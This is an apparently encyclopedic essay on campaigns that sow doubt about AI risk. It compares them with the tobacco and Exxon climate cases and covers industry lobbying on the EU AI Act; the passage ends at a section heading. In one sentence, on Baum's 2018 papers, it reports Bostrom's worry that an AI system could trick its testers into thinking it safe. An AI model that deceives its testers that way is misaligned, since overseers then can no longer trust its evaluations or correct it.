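# Campaigns to sow doubt about AI risk, and their effect on public opinion and regulation

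## What counts as a campaign of doubt

AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes serious harm. It includes harms that AI systems already help to cause, such as fraud and discrimination, and catastrophic risk, which is the chance of mass casualties, loss of human control over AI systems, or extinction. Governments have proposed laws to reduce these risks, and companies and investors have spent money to shape or stop those laws. Critics accuse some of these companies, and allied political groups and officials, of misleading the public about the dangers and the laws, much as tobacco companies did about smoking. Some of the accused reply that the real campaign is the effort to warn people about AI.

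Those who warn about AI risk include some of the field's best-known scientists. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, names Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award in computing. It also cites a May 2023 statement in which many prominent researchers ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio said in a Transformer interview, *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), that several of the concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Opponents often call people who warn of AI catastrophe "doomers", a usually dismissive label.

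People disagree with those who warn about AI risk for different reasons. Some doubt that AI will ever have the abilities that a catastrophe would require. Others think the future is too uncertain to plan for and put present problems first. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) records the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng as holding this view. Still others accept the danger and object only to a particular law.

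Almost everyone in the dispute has something to gain from being believed. Developers and their investors gain when voters think the danger is small or the remedy premature, because delaying a rule postpones its costs. University researchers have grants and reputations to protect. Organisations that warn of catastrophe raise money from donors who fear it. A large developer may even profit from fear if it leads to rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. That would be a form of regulatory capture, in which rules and public bodies come to serve the industry they oversee. An interest in the outcome is therefore, by itself, a poor guide to who is being honest.

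### Four tests

Parties with a stake in the outcome manufacture doubt when they deliberately spread more uncertainty than the evidence warrants. Plenty of doubt about AI risk falls outside that definition. A company that asks a legislator to drop a clause because compliance would cost too much is lobbying, and the legislator knows the company is acting in its own interest. A press office that presents a product favorably is doing public relations.

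An honest mistake, such as one made by the psychologist Steven Pinker, does not count as a campaign of doubt. Pinker once wrote that "there are no projects to build an AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects), though he began the sentence with "As far as I know". In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, Seth Baum (2018) replied that a survey had found 45 such projects, one of them at Pinker's own university, but granted that Pinker may well not have known of any. Baum also mentions no sponsor behind the remark.

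Honest scepticism is harder to set apart, because it can use the same words as the dishonest kind. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, separates intellectual scepticism, which aims at better understanding, from politicised scepticism, which has some other aim. The distinction is sound but hard to use, since it depends on what goes on in someone's head. Four questions come closer to what an outsider can check:

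1. Is the claim false or misleading?
2. Did the speaker have reason to know that?
3. Did the sponsor hide its part?
4. Does the sponsor gain from delay?

A campaign can mislead people without saying anything false. Selective sharing means passing on only the genuine findings that favour one side. False balance means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence or expert opinion is lopsided. Flooding means putting out so much material that accurate information becomes hard to find or recognise. Volume also matters because people rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which is called the illusory truth effect.

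Evidence about what a speaker knew usually comes from documents. A company's own test results may contradict its advertisements, or records may show that it repeated a claim about a bill after someone had pointed out the clause that refutes it.

Sponsors can hide in several ways. Astroturfing makes an organised or paid campaign look like spontaneous public feeling. In the United States, sponsors can also fund a dark-money group, a nonprofit that may spend on political messages without naming its donors. A super PAC, by contrast, is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

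Delay can mean a postponed vote or a later start date for a law. It can also come through pre-emption, in which a federal law or order overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. If no federal rule replaces those laws, the industry gains an indefinite delay.

The first two of the four questions matter most. A campaign that names its sponsor in every advertisement still manufactures doubt if the people running it know that their claims are wrong. Hiding the sponsor wrongs the audience, who would have read the message differently had they known who paid for it, but the argument itself can still be good. A yes to the last question only indicates where to look, because any firm that faces a costly rule gains from delay.

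The tests are easiest to apply in a clear case, as in this hypothetical example. A company learns from its own trials that its model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. While a legislature debates a bill that would force the company to publish such trials, it pays a public relations firm to run a website in the name of local parents and claim there that no trial has ever found such an ability. This is a campaign of doubt because the claim is false, the company knows it, the website hides the company's role, and the company gains if the bill stalls. People can agree on that without estimating the odds of human extinction.

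Suppose a computer scientist has argued for years, in papers that no company paid for, that AI systems will never escape human control. A trade association that likes the argument buys advertisements quoting her, pays for a lecture tour and sends her papers to legislators a week before a vote. She is sincere and nobody can show that she is wrong, so nothing counts against her on the first two tests. The association plainly gains from delay, and whether it hid its part depends on what the advertisements and invitations disclosed.

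Whether the association ran a campaign of doubt depends on how it used her work. If it presented her papers as one expert's view, it was lobbying. If it told legislators that scientists had dismissed the danger, when it had surveys showing that they were divided, it used honest work to make a misleading claim and had reason to know it. The tests have to be applied to each party separately, because the association is responsible for its own claims even if the researcher it sponsored was sincere, and its motives are not evidence against her papers.

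### Why AI is harder to judge than smoking

For catastrophic risk, the first test has to rely on expert opinion, and experts disagree widely. Epidemiologists could settle the case against cigarettes by comparing how often smokers and non-smokers fell ill, but no such comparison is possible for human extinction.

Campaigners on both sides most often quote a figure from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines that followed, which said researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That 5% was the median answer. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the survey's general question, about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", drew 1,321 answers with a mean of 16.2%, and that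 the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The mean is three times the median, which suggests that a minority gave very high estimates. Because the answers vary so widely, the 5% figure describes few researchers' positions.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking researchers for a probability at all. They argue that this treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and hides their uncertainty, and they note that the group behind the survey focuses on existential risk. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers a related complaint, that the result depends on the wording. It reports that four versions of the question gave similar results, with a median of 5% in three and 10% in the other. That is a fair defence against the charge that the question was loaded, but it doesn't show that the respondents can forecast.

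O'Donovan and colleagues ran their own survey in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. In an open question, they asked researchers what one thing about AI worried them most. About 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse, 9% for misinformation and 7% for jobs. When asked to weigh risks against benefits, 87% said the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, and 9% said the risks were greater. In an earlier official survey of the British public, 28% thought the risks were greater.

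The 3% and the 5% measure different things, so neither survey refutes the other. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can still name misinformation as the top worry, because misinformation is already a problem. The 3% also excludes "alignment and control" (whether AI follows human values and stays under human control), which O'Donovan and colleagues counted as a separate worry, at 4%. Their response rate was 7.6%, they concede that people interested in such questions were more likely to answer, and the answers are more than two years old. Still, the result shows that catastrophe was not what most AI researchers worried about first, but it doesn't show how likely they thought catastrophe was.

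The most recent of these expert exercises asked about a nearer future and a lower threshold. In late 2025 Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, put 24 AI risks to 272 experts over three rounds, and between rounds the experts saw one another's reasons. If organisations and governments carried on as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years. With practical safeguards in place, five risks stayed above 10%:

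- dangerous capabilities in AI systems
- weapons and cyberattacks
- environmental harm
- inequality and unemployment
- concentration of power

Under business as usual, dangerous capabilities scored highest, at 21.5%. But "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democratic norms. A $100 billion loss is far less severe than extinction. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

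They also cite a forecasting tournament that put extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Both that figure and the 21.5% are genuine, so a campaigner can choose the more alarming or the more reassuring one without saying anything false. Kauk also put the extinction question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk warns that people who ask a chatbot may come away believing in a consensus that does not exist among humans.

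*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to an official summary of the science. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain commissioned the series, and more than 100 experts contributed to this edition, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The contributors come from more than one camp. Bengio, the chair, is prominent in warning about AI risk, and the others include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, known for arguing that AI is a "normal" technology.

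Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole, and find the evidence uneven. Harms from AI-generated media, for instance, now have solid empirical support, while the case for dangers from future systems rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They report that experts disagree about loss of control. Some find even human extinction plausible, while others think such outcomes implausible because AI will never gain the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems available at the time could not yet cause loss of control, but their evidence dates from before December 2025, which is old for this field.

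They trace the disagreement to different expectations about what future AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will deploy it. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues fits the first: researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than others to worry about existential risk or alignment (5% compared with 1%). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* adds that many skilled researchers have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. That may explain some of the scepticism, though a sceptic could answer that people who study AI safety tend to be worried before they start.

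Nobody can fairly call it a lie to say that AI will not cause a catastrophe, or that it probably will. But the first test still applies to many other claims. Readers can check what a bill requires by reading it, and they can usually check who paid for an advertisement, what a company's own trials found, and how many people AI-assisted fraud has hurt. They can also check statements about expert opinion. "No serious scientist believes this" is false whatever the true risk turns out to be, and so is "scientists agree that AI will kill us".

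Writers who catalogue scepticism about AI risk have not always respected that limit. Yampolskiy, who argues that advanced AI is dangerous, sorted the objections into six groups, including objections about priorities ("too far off to matter"), technical objections ("we can always just turn it off") and ethical ones. He also pointed to a real conflict of interest among researchers and executives whose careers depend on unobstructed development. But he defined denial as doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk", by which he chiefly meant the consensus of the AI safety community. The surveys show no such agreement among AI researchers at large, at least about catastrophe. He accepted that "skepticism" is the fairer word for doubts about future superintelligent systems, where the evidence is weaker.

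Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reviewed the same subject two years later and sorted the objections by the kind of mistaken thinking they saw in each, which largely assumes the objections are wrong. They were more careful about motives, and wrote that they could not in good faith say whether any sceptic had an ulterior motive.

### Baum's two papers of 2018

The worry that someone might exploit this uncertainty predates all the laws now in dispute. Baum, who directs the research organisation Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), set it out in two 2018 papers on superintelligence, a possible future AI much smarter than humans. According to Baum's *October Newsletter*, the first paper "lays out the problem" and the second deals with remedies.

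In the first paper, Baum asked whether the tobacco industry's methods could spread to AI. He found that people already used scepticism about superintelligence for political ends, though far less than they used scepticism about climate change. According to GCRI's summary of the paper, *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, some AI researchers seemed to profess scepticism about superintelligence to protect their field's funding and reputation, and there were hints that some companies did something similar.

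Baum predicted that if scepticism did become a political weapon, it could work very well. Uncertainty about a technology that does not yet exist is hard to resolve. Many of the experts best placed to judge the danger also build the technology, whereas the scientists who studied smoking and cancer were not tobacco growers. Mainstream computer science already had many sceptics whom the public would find more persuasive because they had no industry ties. Some of the companies also ran the search engines and social networks through which people get their information. Baum thought companies could also do the opposite and profess concern in order to look responsible and escape regulation.

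In the second paper, Baum expected that corporate disinformation, meaning falsehood with intent to deceive, could be funded on a large scale because of the profits at stake, and that governments or concerned citizens might spread it too. He defined misinformation even more broadly, to include both claims that are clearly false, like Pinker's, and claims in open debates that may later prove false. One of his examples is a dispute between two theorists of superintelligence. Nick Bostrom worries that a dangerous system could trick its testers into thinking it safe, while Ben Goertzel expects testers to see the danger before a system becomes that capable. For any given system one of them must be wrong, and by Baum's definition that person has spread misinformation. This definition may help in studying how errors spread, but it doesn't help in judging campaigns, because it ignores what the speaker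 had reason to know and so puts someone who is honestly mistaken in the same class as a liar.

Baum took no side on whether the sceptics were right, and he did not claim to have found a campaign. Superintelligence sceptics were not running advertisements or other costly operations, and he saw "only hints" among AI companies of the corporate misinformation familiar from other industries.

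## Tobacco and climate change

Historians know in unusual detail how the cigarette companies spread doubt, because they can read the companies' internal documents. They have fewer such documents from the oil industry.

### The cigarette companies

Two surgeons linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and a paper in a leading medical journal confirmed the link in 1950, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. In December 1953, the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. PBS's *A Council of War* dates the meeting to 15 December. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* dates it to 14 December and names Paul Hahn, president of the American Tobacco Company, as the organiser. In a memo of 24 December, Hill & Knowlton's staff described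 the link to cancer as "a serious problem of public relations".

John Hill, who ran the firm and had quit smoking for his health, advised against simple denial. The historian Allan Brandt writes in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* that Hill expected the public to discount advertising as self-interested, whereas science had a reputation for impartiality. Hill and his colleagues rejected personal attacks on researchers and blanket assurances of safety. Instead, the staff looked for scientists who already doubted the link between smoking and cancer, distrusted statistical methods or had other theories about what caused the disease. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Hill & Knowlton*, Hill wanted the industry to demand more research and publicise a major scientific controversy.

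In January 1954, tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement, in 448 newspapers. They said they believed their products were not injurious to health, promised to help pay for research, and announced a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee. In court half a century later, they argued that they had meant these pledges and kept them. The advertisement named its sponsors, but the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton ran the committee. PBS noted that after 40 years and tens of millions of dollars, the committee had still found no proof that smoking causes any disease.

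The sugar industry had a similar body before the cigarette makers did. Sugar producers set up a research foundation in 1943 to support their own position, and the tobacco committee later hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*.

The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. Two years later, cigarette packs had to carry a one-line warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, describes how tobacco companies lobbied for this warning and fought anything stronger, including a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on every pack. Weak federal rules then pre-empted tougher state ones.

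The most famous document in the files is a 1969 proposal to add defensive text to the advertisements of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. Someone at the company wrote in it that "Doubt is our product", and explained that doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. In the next part, which is quoted less often, the writer expected that a controversy would give the company a chance to put across "the real facts about smoking and health". SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* offers only an educated guess at who the writer was. The memo proves that someone at the company wanted to create doubt for commercial reasons, but not that the writer knew the doubt was unfounded.

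Three years later Fred Panzer, a vice president of the industry's lobby group, the Tobacco Institute, described the strategy of the past two decades as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". According to SourceWatch's *Roper Proposal*, he thought the industry had used it in litigation, politics and public opinion. From the 1970s the companies applied similar methods to the evidence on second-hand smoke, as a chapter published by the European Environment Agency describes.

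Merrell Williams, who worked for one of Brown & Williamson's law firms, helped bring the files into the open by stealing confidential documents. Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo* traces their route to Congress and, through an anonymous sender who used the name "Mr. Butts", to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). In one of them, from July 1963, Brown & Williamson's general counsel assessed the Surgeon General's coming report and conceded that nicotine was addictive. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) introduced a medical journal's series of articles on the documents.

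In 1998 the four largest tobacco companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general. They paid an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* reports that the settlement also dissolved three industry research bodies, including the successor to the 1954 committee. In 2006, after seven years of litigation, a federal judge held the companies liable for conspiracy and racketeering and ordered them to publish corrective statements, according to Wigmore's *RICO Decision Against the Tobacco Companies*.

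By then the industry had a new defence, which the historian Robert Proctor describes in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007). Companies told juries that everyone had always known smoking was harmful, so a person who took it up in 1962 had only himself to blame. During the years when everyone supposedly knew this, the companies had been telling the public that the question was open.

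### What Exxon's scientists projected

In 1977 James Black, a scientist at Exxon, showed the company's management committee a graph projecting that carbon dioxide would make the Earth hotter than it had been for at least 150,000 years. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers for *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023) and found 16 projections of global temperature from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of them, usually with academic partners.

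Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the temperatures recorded up to 2019 or to the end of the projection. They called a projection accurate if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Ten of the 16 projections (63%) passed. When they counted all the projections from one graph or table as a single forecast, 10 of 12 (83%) passed. When they allowed for errors in predicting carbon dioxide emissions, 75% passed with either way of counting.

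These percentages are the share of forecasts that passed, but they are often misread as a measure of how close each forecast was. The California report, for example, says that Exxon's researchers modelled warming "with 63%-83% accuracy". Passing is also easier for a forecast with wide error bars.

A second measure, the skill score, avoids that problem by comparing a projection's error with the error of assuming no warming. A score of 100% is perfect, and zero is no better than assuming no warming. The 16 projections averaged 67%. Eighteen academic and government projections from the same era averaged 69%, and the forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%. On average, the company's scientists expected 0.20°C of warming per decade and the outside scientists expected 0.19°C.

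In 1988 an internal Exxon memo set out a public position, which was to "emphasize the uncertainty" in climate science. The company's scientists had reported about as much uncertainty as outside researchers did (±21% against ±16%), and their range ruled out zero human-caused warming. They had also estimated that the human effect would become detectable in 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, announced in 1995 that scientists had detected it. Lee Raymond, chief executive of what was by then ExxonMobil, still wrote in 2000 that science could not confirm that fossil fuels had led to any significant warming. His successor, Rex Tillerson, called climate models "not competent" in 2013.

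Two of the three researchers have given expert input to plaintiffs suing oil companies, which is a reason to check their work. Others can do so because the documents are public. A stronger objection is that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999, so doubts that Mobil advertised before then do not show that Exxon contradicted its own scientists. Later statements by Raymond and Tillerson do show this. The company also did not keep all its research secret, since five of the 12 documents with projections were published papers. Supran and colleagues make the narrower, well-supported claim that executives told the public things the company's own research contradicted.

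### Trade groups and think tanks

Oil and coal companies sowed much of their doubt about climate change through other organisations. Chevron, ExxonMobil, BP, Shell and others were involved for decades in disinformation campaigns run through trade associations and front groups, according to the review *Disinformation as an obstructionist strategy in climate change mitigation*.

American energy companies and manufacturers formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989, and it lobbied against binding cuts in emissions until it closed in 2002. In 1995 its technical advisers drafted a primer in which they accepted the basic science of the greenhouse effect and called the leading contrarian theories unconvincing. Documents disclosed in a lawsuit showed that the coalition removed the passage about those theories before distributing the primer.

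In April 1998, a few months after governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol on emissions, a team convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a communications plan. The team would count it a victory when average citizens recognised the "uncertainties in climate science". It proposed to recruit and train scientists who had no long record in the climate debate, so that reporters would hear from new people. The draft leaked within weeks. It is good evidence of what the team wanted, but not of how much of the plan was carried out.

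Of 141 books promoting environmental scepticism published between 1972 and 2005, 130 had ties to conservative think tanks. Farrell (2015), in *Network structure and influence of the climate change counter-movement*, tried to measure how corporate money was related to such work. He mapped 4,556 people with ties to 164 organisations that disputed mainstream climate science, and collected 40,785 of the organisations' texts from 1993 to 2013. He then used tax records to identify which organisations had received money from ExxonMobil or from the family foundations of the Koch brothers, who own an industrial conglomerate.

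Farrell compared the organisations' texts with news coverage using cosine similarity, a measure of how closely the wording of two texts matches. Organisations funded by either source held more central positions in the network, and their language was closer to that of the news. The amount they received made no measurable difference to how central they were. Similarity to news coverage and to presidents' statements rose over the period, but similarity to speeches in Congress did not. In a companion analysis of the same texts, Farrell found that groups with corporate funding were more likely to write polarising material.

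Farrell takes this as evidence that corporate ties brought a group into a small circle of influence. The causation could also run the other way, since donors may prefer groups that are already prominent. Shared vocabulary is also weak evidence of persuasion, because a newspaper article that rebuts a think tank's claim will use many of the same words.

*Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* (Coan, Boussalis and colleagues, 2021) used a model trained on hand-labelled paragraphs to sort the claims in 255,449 documents that 20 conservative think tanks and 33 blogs published between 1998 and 2020. In the early years, the think tanks divided their attention about equally between attacking climate science and scientists and arguing that solutions would not work. From 2008, as climate legislation became likely in the United States, they argued mostly that solutions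 would not work. In the spring of 2009, while the House of Representatives was considering a bill to cap emissions, more than 40% of the think tanks' claims were that climate policy does harm.

This change makes dishonesty harder to prove. Anyone can check a claim that the planet is not warming against temperature records, but an honest economist might forecast that a bill will damage the economy. Coan and colleagues acknowledge that a few of the claims on their list, such as the claim that carbon capture is unproven, also have mainstream supporters. They also found, in a comparison of only 14 think tanks, that those relying more on ten well-connected conservative donors devoted more of their output to attacking science and scientists.

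Some climate sceptics took no industry money. In *A Closer Look at Climate Change Skepticism*, the NASA climatologist Claire Parkinson says people assume the oil industry has bought any scientist who disagrees with the mainstream view, but "that's not always true".

### The cost of delay

Estimates of the harm are much weaker than the evidence of intent. The firmest figure comes from Landman and Glantz (2009), who report that political and administrative tactics designed by Philip Morris, which the company called "sand in the gears", delayed the US Environmental Protection Agency's assessment of second-hand smoke by two and a half years, until December 1992. Historians can date this delay because it affected a single report by a single agency.

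To work out how many deaths such a delay caused, a researcher would have to estimate which rules an earlier report would have led to, how many people would have breathed less smoke as a result, and how many of them would otherwise have died. The full title of *The perils of ignoring history*, an article comparing food companies with tobacco companies, includes the words "millions died". Smoking has killed millions, but how many of them would have quit sooner if the companies had been honest would have to be estimated separately. Part of the delay before 1964 also arose because researchers were still working out how to infer causes from statistics.

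The figures for climate change are larger but even less useful for measuring the campaigns' effect. The Stern Review, which the British government commissioned, estimated that failing to act would cost 5% of economic output a year in the long run, and possibly as much as 20%, compared with about 1% for cutting emissions. Those estimates cover inaction from any cause, including cheap coal and the difficulty of getting nearly 200 countries to agree.

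### A catalogue of tactics

Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021), in *The science of spin*, compared five cases: the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, the maker of the weedkiller atrazine, and the Marshall Institute, a think tank that disputed climate science, together with scientists associated with it. They listed 28 tactics, among them hiding a sponsor's involvement, blaming other causes and swamping regulators with work. All five had used these:

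- attacking the design of unwelcome studies over flaws that barely affect the result
- recruiting reputable people to defend the industry's position
- misrepresenting data, for instance by picking out favourable results
- using absolute or exaggerated language, such as "junk science"
- gaining undue influence over government bodies and laws

Campaigns choose tactics to suit their audience. They criticize a study's design when addressing scientists, and appeal to journalistic balance to reach the general public through the press.

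Goldberg and Vandenberg argue that the five shared tactics are the most effective ones and the strongest sign of manufactured doubt, but their evidence supports neither claim. They did not measure whether any tactic changed anyone's mind, and they studied only organisations already known for spreading doubt. Honest companies and environmental groups also criticise studies, hire experts and lobby governments, so Goldberg and Vandenberg might have found several of the same tactics if they had included some for comparison. They also note that they did not review the literature systematically and often had to infer intent. The catalogue is useful for deciding what to investigate, but an organisation that uses these tactics is not necessarily manufacturing doubt.

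### Proof from the files

An outsider could have shown without internal documents that the cigarette makers were wrong and that they profited from delay, but the documents also showed what the companies had known. The UCSF Industry Documents Library now holds 14 million of them, which anyone can search. The climate documents came out through journalists, lawsuits and freedom of information requests, mostly decades after the events. Companies can also learn from these disclosures. Goldberg and Vandenberg list several ways of hiding involvement, including routing communications through lawyers so that legal privilege covers them.

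Bommasani and colleagues draw their main lessons for AI from this problem. They argue that the law should require developers to disclose their safety practices and test results, because developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do. Outside experts should verify what developers disclose, because the tobacco companies managed to distort even evidence that was already public. They also argue that governments should not wait for harm before acting. People can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode, and the oil companies' simulations were informative long before the warming was obvious.

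They add that they are not suggesting that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies, and point out that many developers have published safety frameworks. Their choice of cases is open to criticism because smoking, global warming, insecure computer networks and cars without seat belts all turned out to be real dangers. A government facing a new technology does not yet know whether the warnings are right, so a fairer sample would include some false alarms.

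Supran and colleagues found that academic and government scientists knew as much about climate change as Exxon did, so governments did not lack the information. This weakens Bommasani and colleagues' argument that independent assessment of the energy companies' research could have led to better policy. Tobacco is not a perfect match either, since the studies that linked smoking to cancer came from outside the industry. The case for disclosure is stronger for AI than it was for oil, because outsiders who want to study an unreleased AI model depend on its developer for access. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend legal protection for whistleblowers, so that an employee with evidence of danger would not have to secretly copy company documents, as Merrell Williams did.

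## The European Union's AI Act, 2023 to 2026

Journalists and campaigners obtained some of the AI companies' private papers on the European Union's AI Act while officials were still negotiating it, whereas the tobacco companies' files took decades to come out. Most of the papers came from freedom of information requests. They let anyone compare the companies' public statements, their requests to officials and the text that followed.

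### What the Act requires

The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposed the Act in 2021. The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets strict rules for "high-risk" uses and few rules for most others. High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at school, and those that police and border authorities use. Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements such as transparency and human oversight.

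The high-risk rules mainly address present harms such as discrimination. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, which people can adapt to many tasks. These rules address catastrophic risk. They require developers of the most capable models to identify and reduce "systemic risks", such as a loss of human oversight.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts were to apply in stages. The bans applied from February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk AI inside products such as toys and medical devices a year later.

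### The negotiations of 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged the US Congress to create an agency to license the most powerful AI systems. He then toured world capitals and called for global regulation. In June *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) published a seven-page white paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022.

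OpenAI argued in the white paper that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system by itself. It asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. It said labelling rules elsewhere in the Act were enough. It also wanted exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions, or exam questions that a person would then check.

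The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain the amendment and no longer treated general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. Lawmakers had also added an exemption close to the one OpenAI wanted. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had commented at policymakers' request and supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

OpenAI's two positions are less contradictory than they seem, because Altman had asked Congress to license only the most powerful systems. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, made a stronger criticism when he said that OpenAI boasted to politicians about its safety measures but refused when anyone proposed making them the legal minimum. Altman also told reporters that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, but later said it had no plans to leave.

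Google and Microsoft wanted the duties to fall on companies that put AI to a risky use, and not on those that build the underlying model. Their position papers from the final talks between the Parliament, the Commission and the member states appear in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The papers contain very specific requests:

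- Microsoft wanted to delete references to independent experts, and to exempt models that were not on the market.
- Google wanted rules only for the most capable models, and only when someone deployed them for high-risk purposes.
- Both wanted to drop a duty to disclose copyrighted training material, and to limit labelling in a way that would have left out chatbots' text.
- Meta sent governments a 134-page table that set its own wording for dozens of articles beside the three institutions' drafts.

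The companies also had far more access than their critics. Of 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. Members of the European Parliament held 185 of their 277 meetings with industry. These counts don't show whose arguments changed the text.

European firms made the same argument in public. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was by then an adviser to the French AI company Mistral, wrote that the Parliament's provisions would in effect ban European language models. He helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of "disproportionate compliance costs" and a productivity gap with the United States. By November, France, Germany and Italy were reportedly resisting any rules for the models, and the Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting.

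Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) attributes this turn to lobbying by the large American companies. *Byte by byte* also records a simpler motive, France's hope of building its own AI industry around Mistral.

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks. They weakened the duties for general-purpose models and left much of the detail to a voluntary code, but kept some binding duties over the objections of those who wanted none.

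Industry got more of what it wanted on high-risk systems. The Commission had first proposed treating every system in the listed areas as high-risk. In late October the negotiators agreed in principle on a filter that let providers judge for themselves whether their systems posed a significant risk. The Parliament's legal service had warned that this left providers "wide room" to decide whether the strict rules applied.

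Most of this was ordinary lobbying. Cédric O's prediction about Mistral was the boldest public claim. Mistral's survival does not disprove it, because the draft he criticized never became law.

### The code of practice

The voluntary code was meant to explain how developers of general-purpose models could comply with the Act. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission appointed 13 experts to draft it, starting in September 2024, and that about 1,000 participants commented. The US mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that European regulation could "kill" AI.

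Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with the German group LobbyControl, draws on insider interviews and confidential lobbying papers. In one of these papers, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Google and Microsoft, in identical wording, asked the experts writing the drafts to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the risks that developers must check for to an optional list. The experts did so in the third draft, where they also replaced a ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright with a promise of "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output.

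The identical wording is good evidence that the two companies coordinated, and the drafters did what the companies asked. The papers don't show whether the drafters found the argument convincing or feared that the companies would refuse to sign. A civil society representative suspected the latter, and said the code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures.

The developers had dedicated workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups. About 350 other organisations had to submit questions in advance and vote on which ones the chairs should answer, and during meetings they could respond only with emojis. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, where they were told that only minor changes were still possible. Google complained to the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" the developers. They did outnumber the developers,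 but Tech Policy Press reports that the developers also had one-to-one meetings and exclusive access to the latest text.

Fortune (2025) reported in March that lawmakers who had helped shape the Act feared the Commission was giving in to the companies and the Trump administration. In a letter quoted by ANSA (2025), they called it "dangerous" and "undemocratic" to reinterpret and narrow an agreed law through a code of practice.

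The EU published the final code in July 2025, and Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). Meta had said much the same in its confidential paper, so its public and private positions were consistent on this point. OpenAI and Mistral signed. A commentary in Pulse-Z treats Meta's refusal as evidence that industry had not fully shaped the code to suit its interests. That is fair, though the refusal shows only that the code still included terms one company would not accept.

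### "Simplification" and the delay

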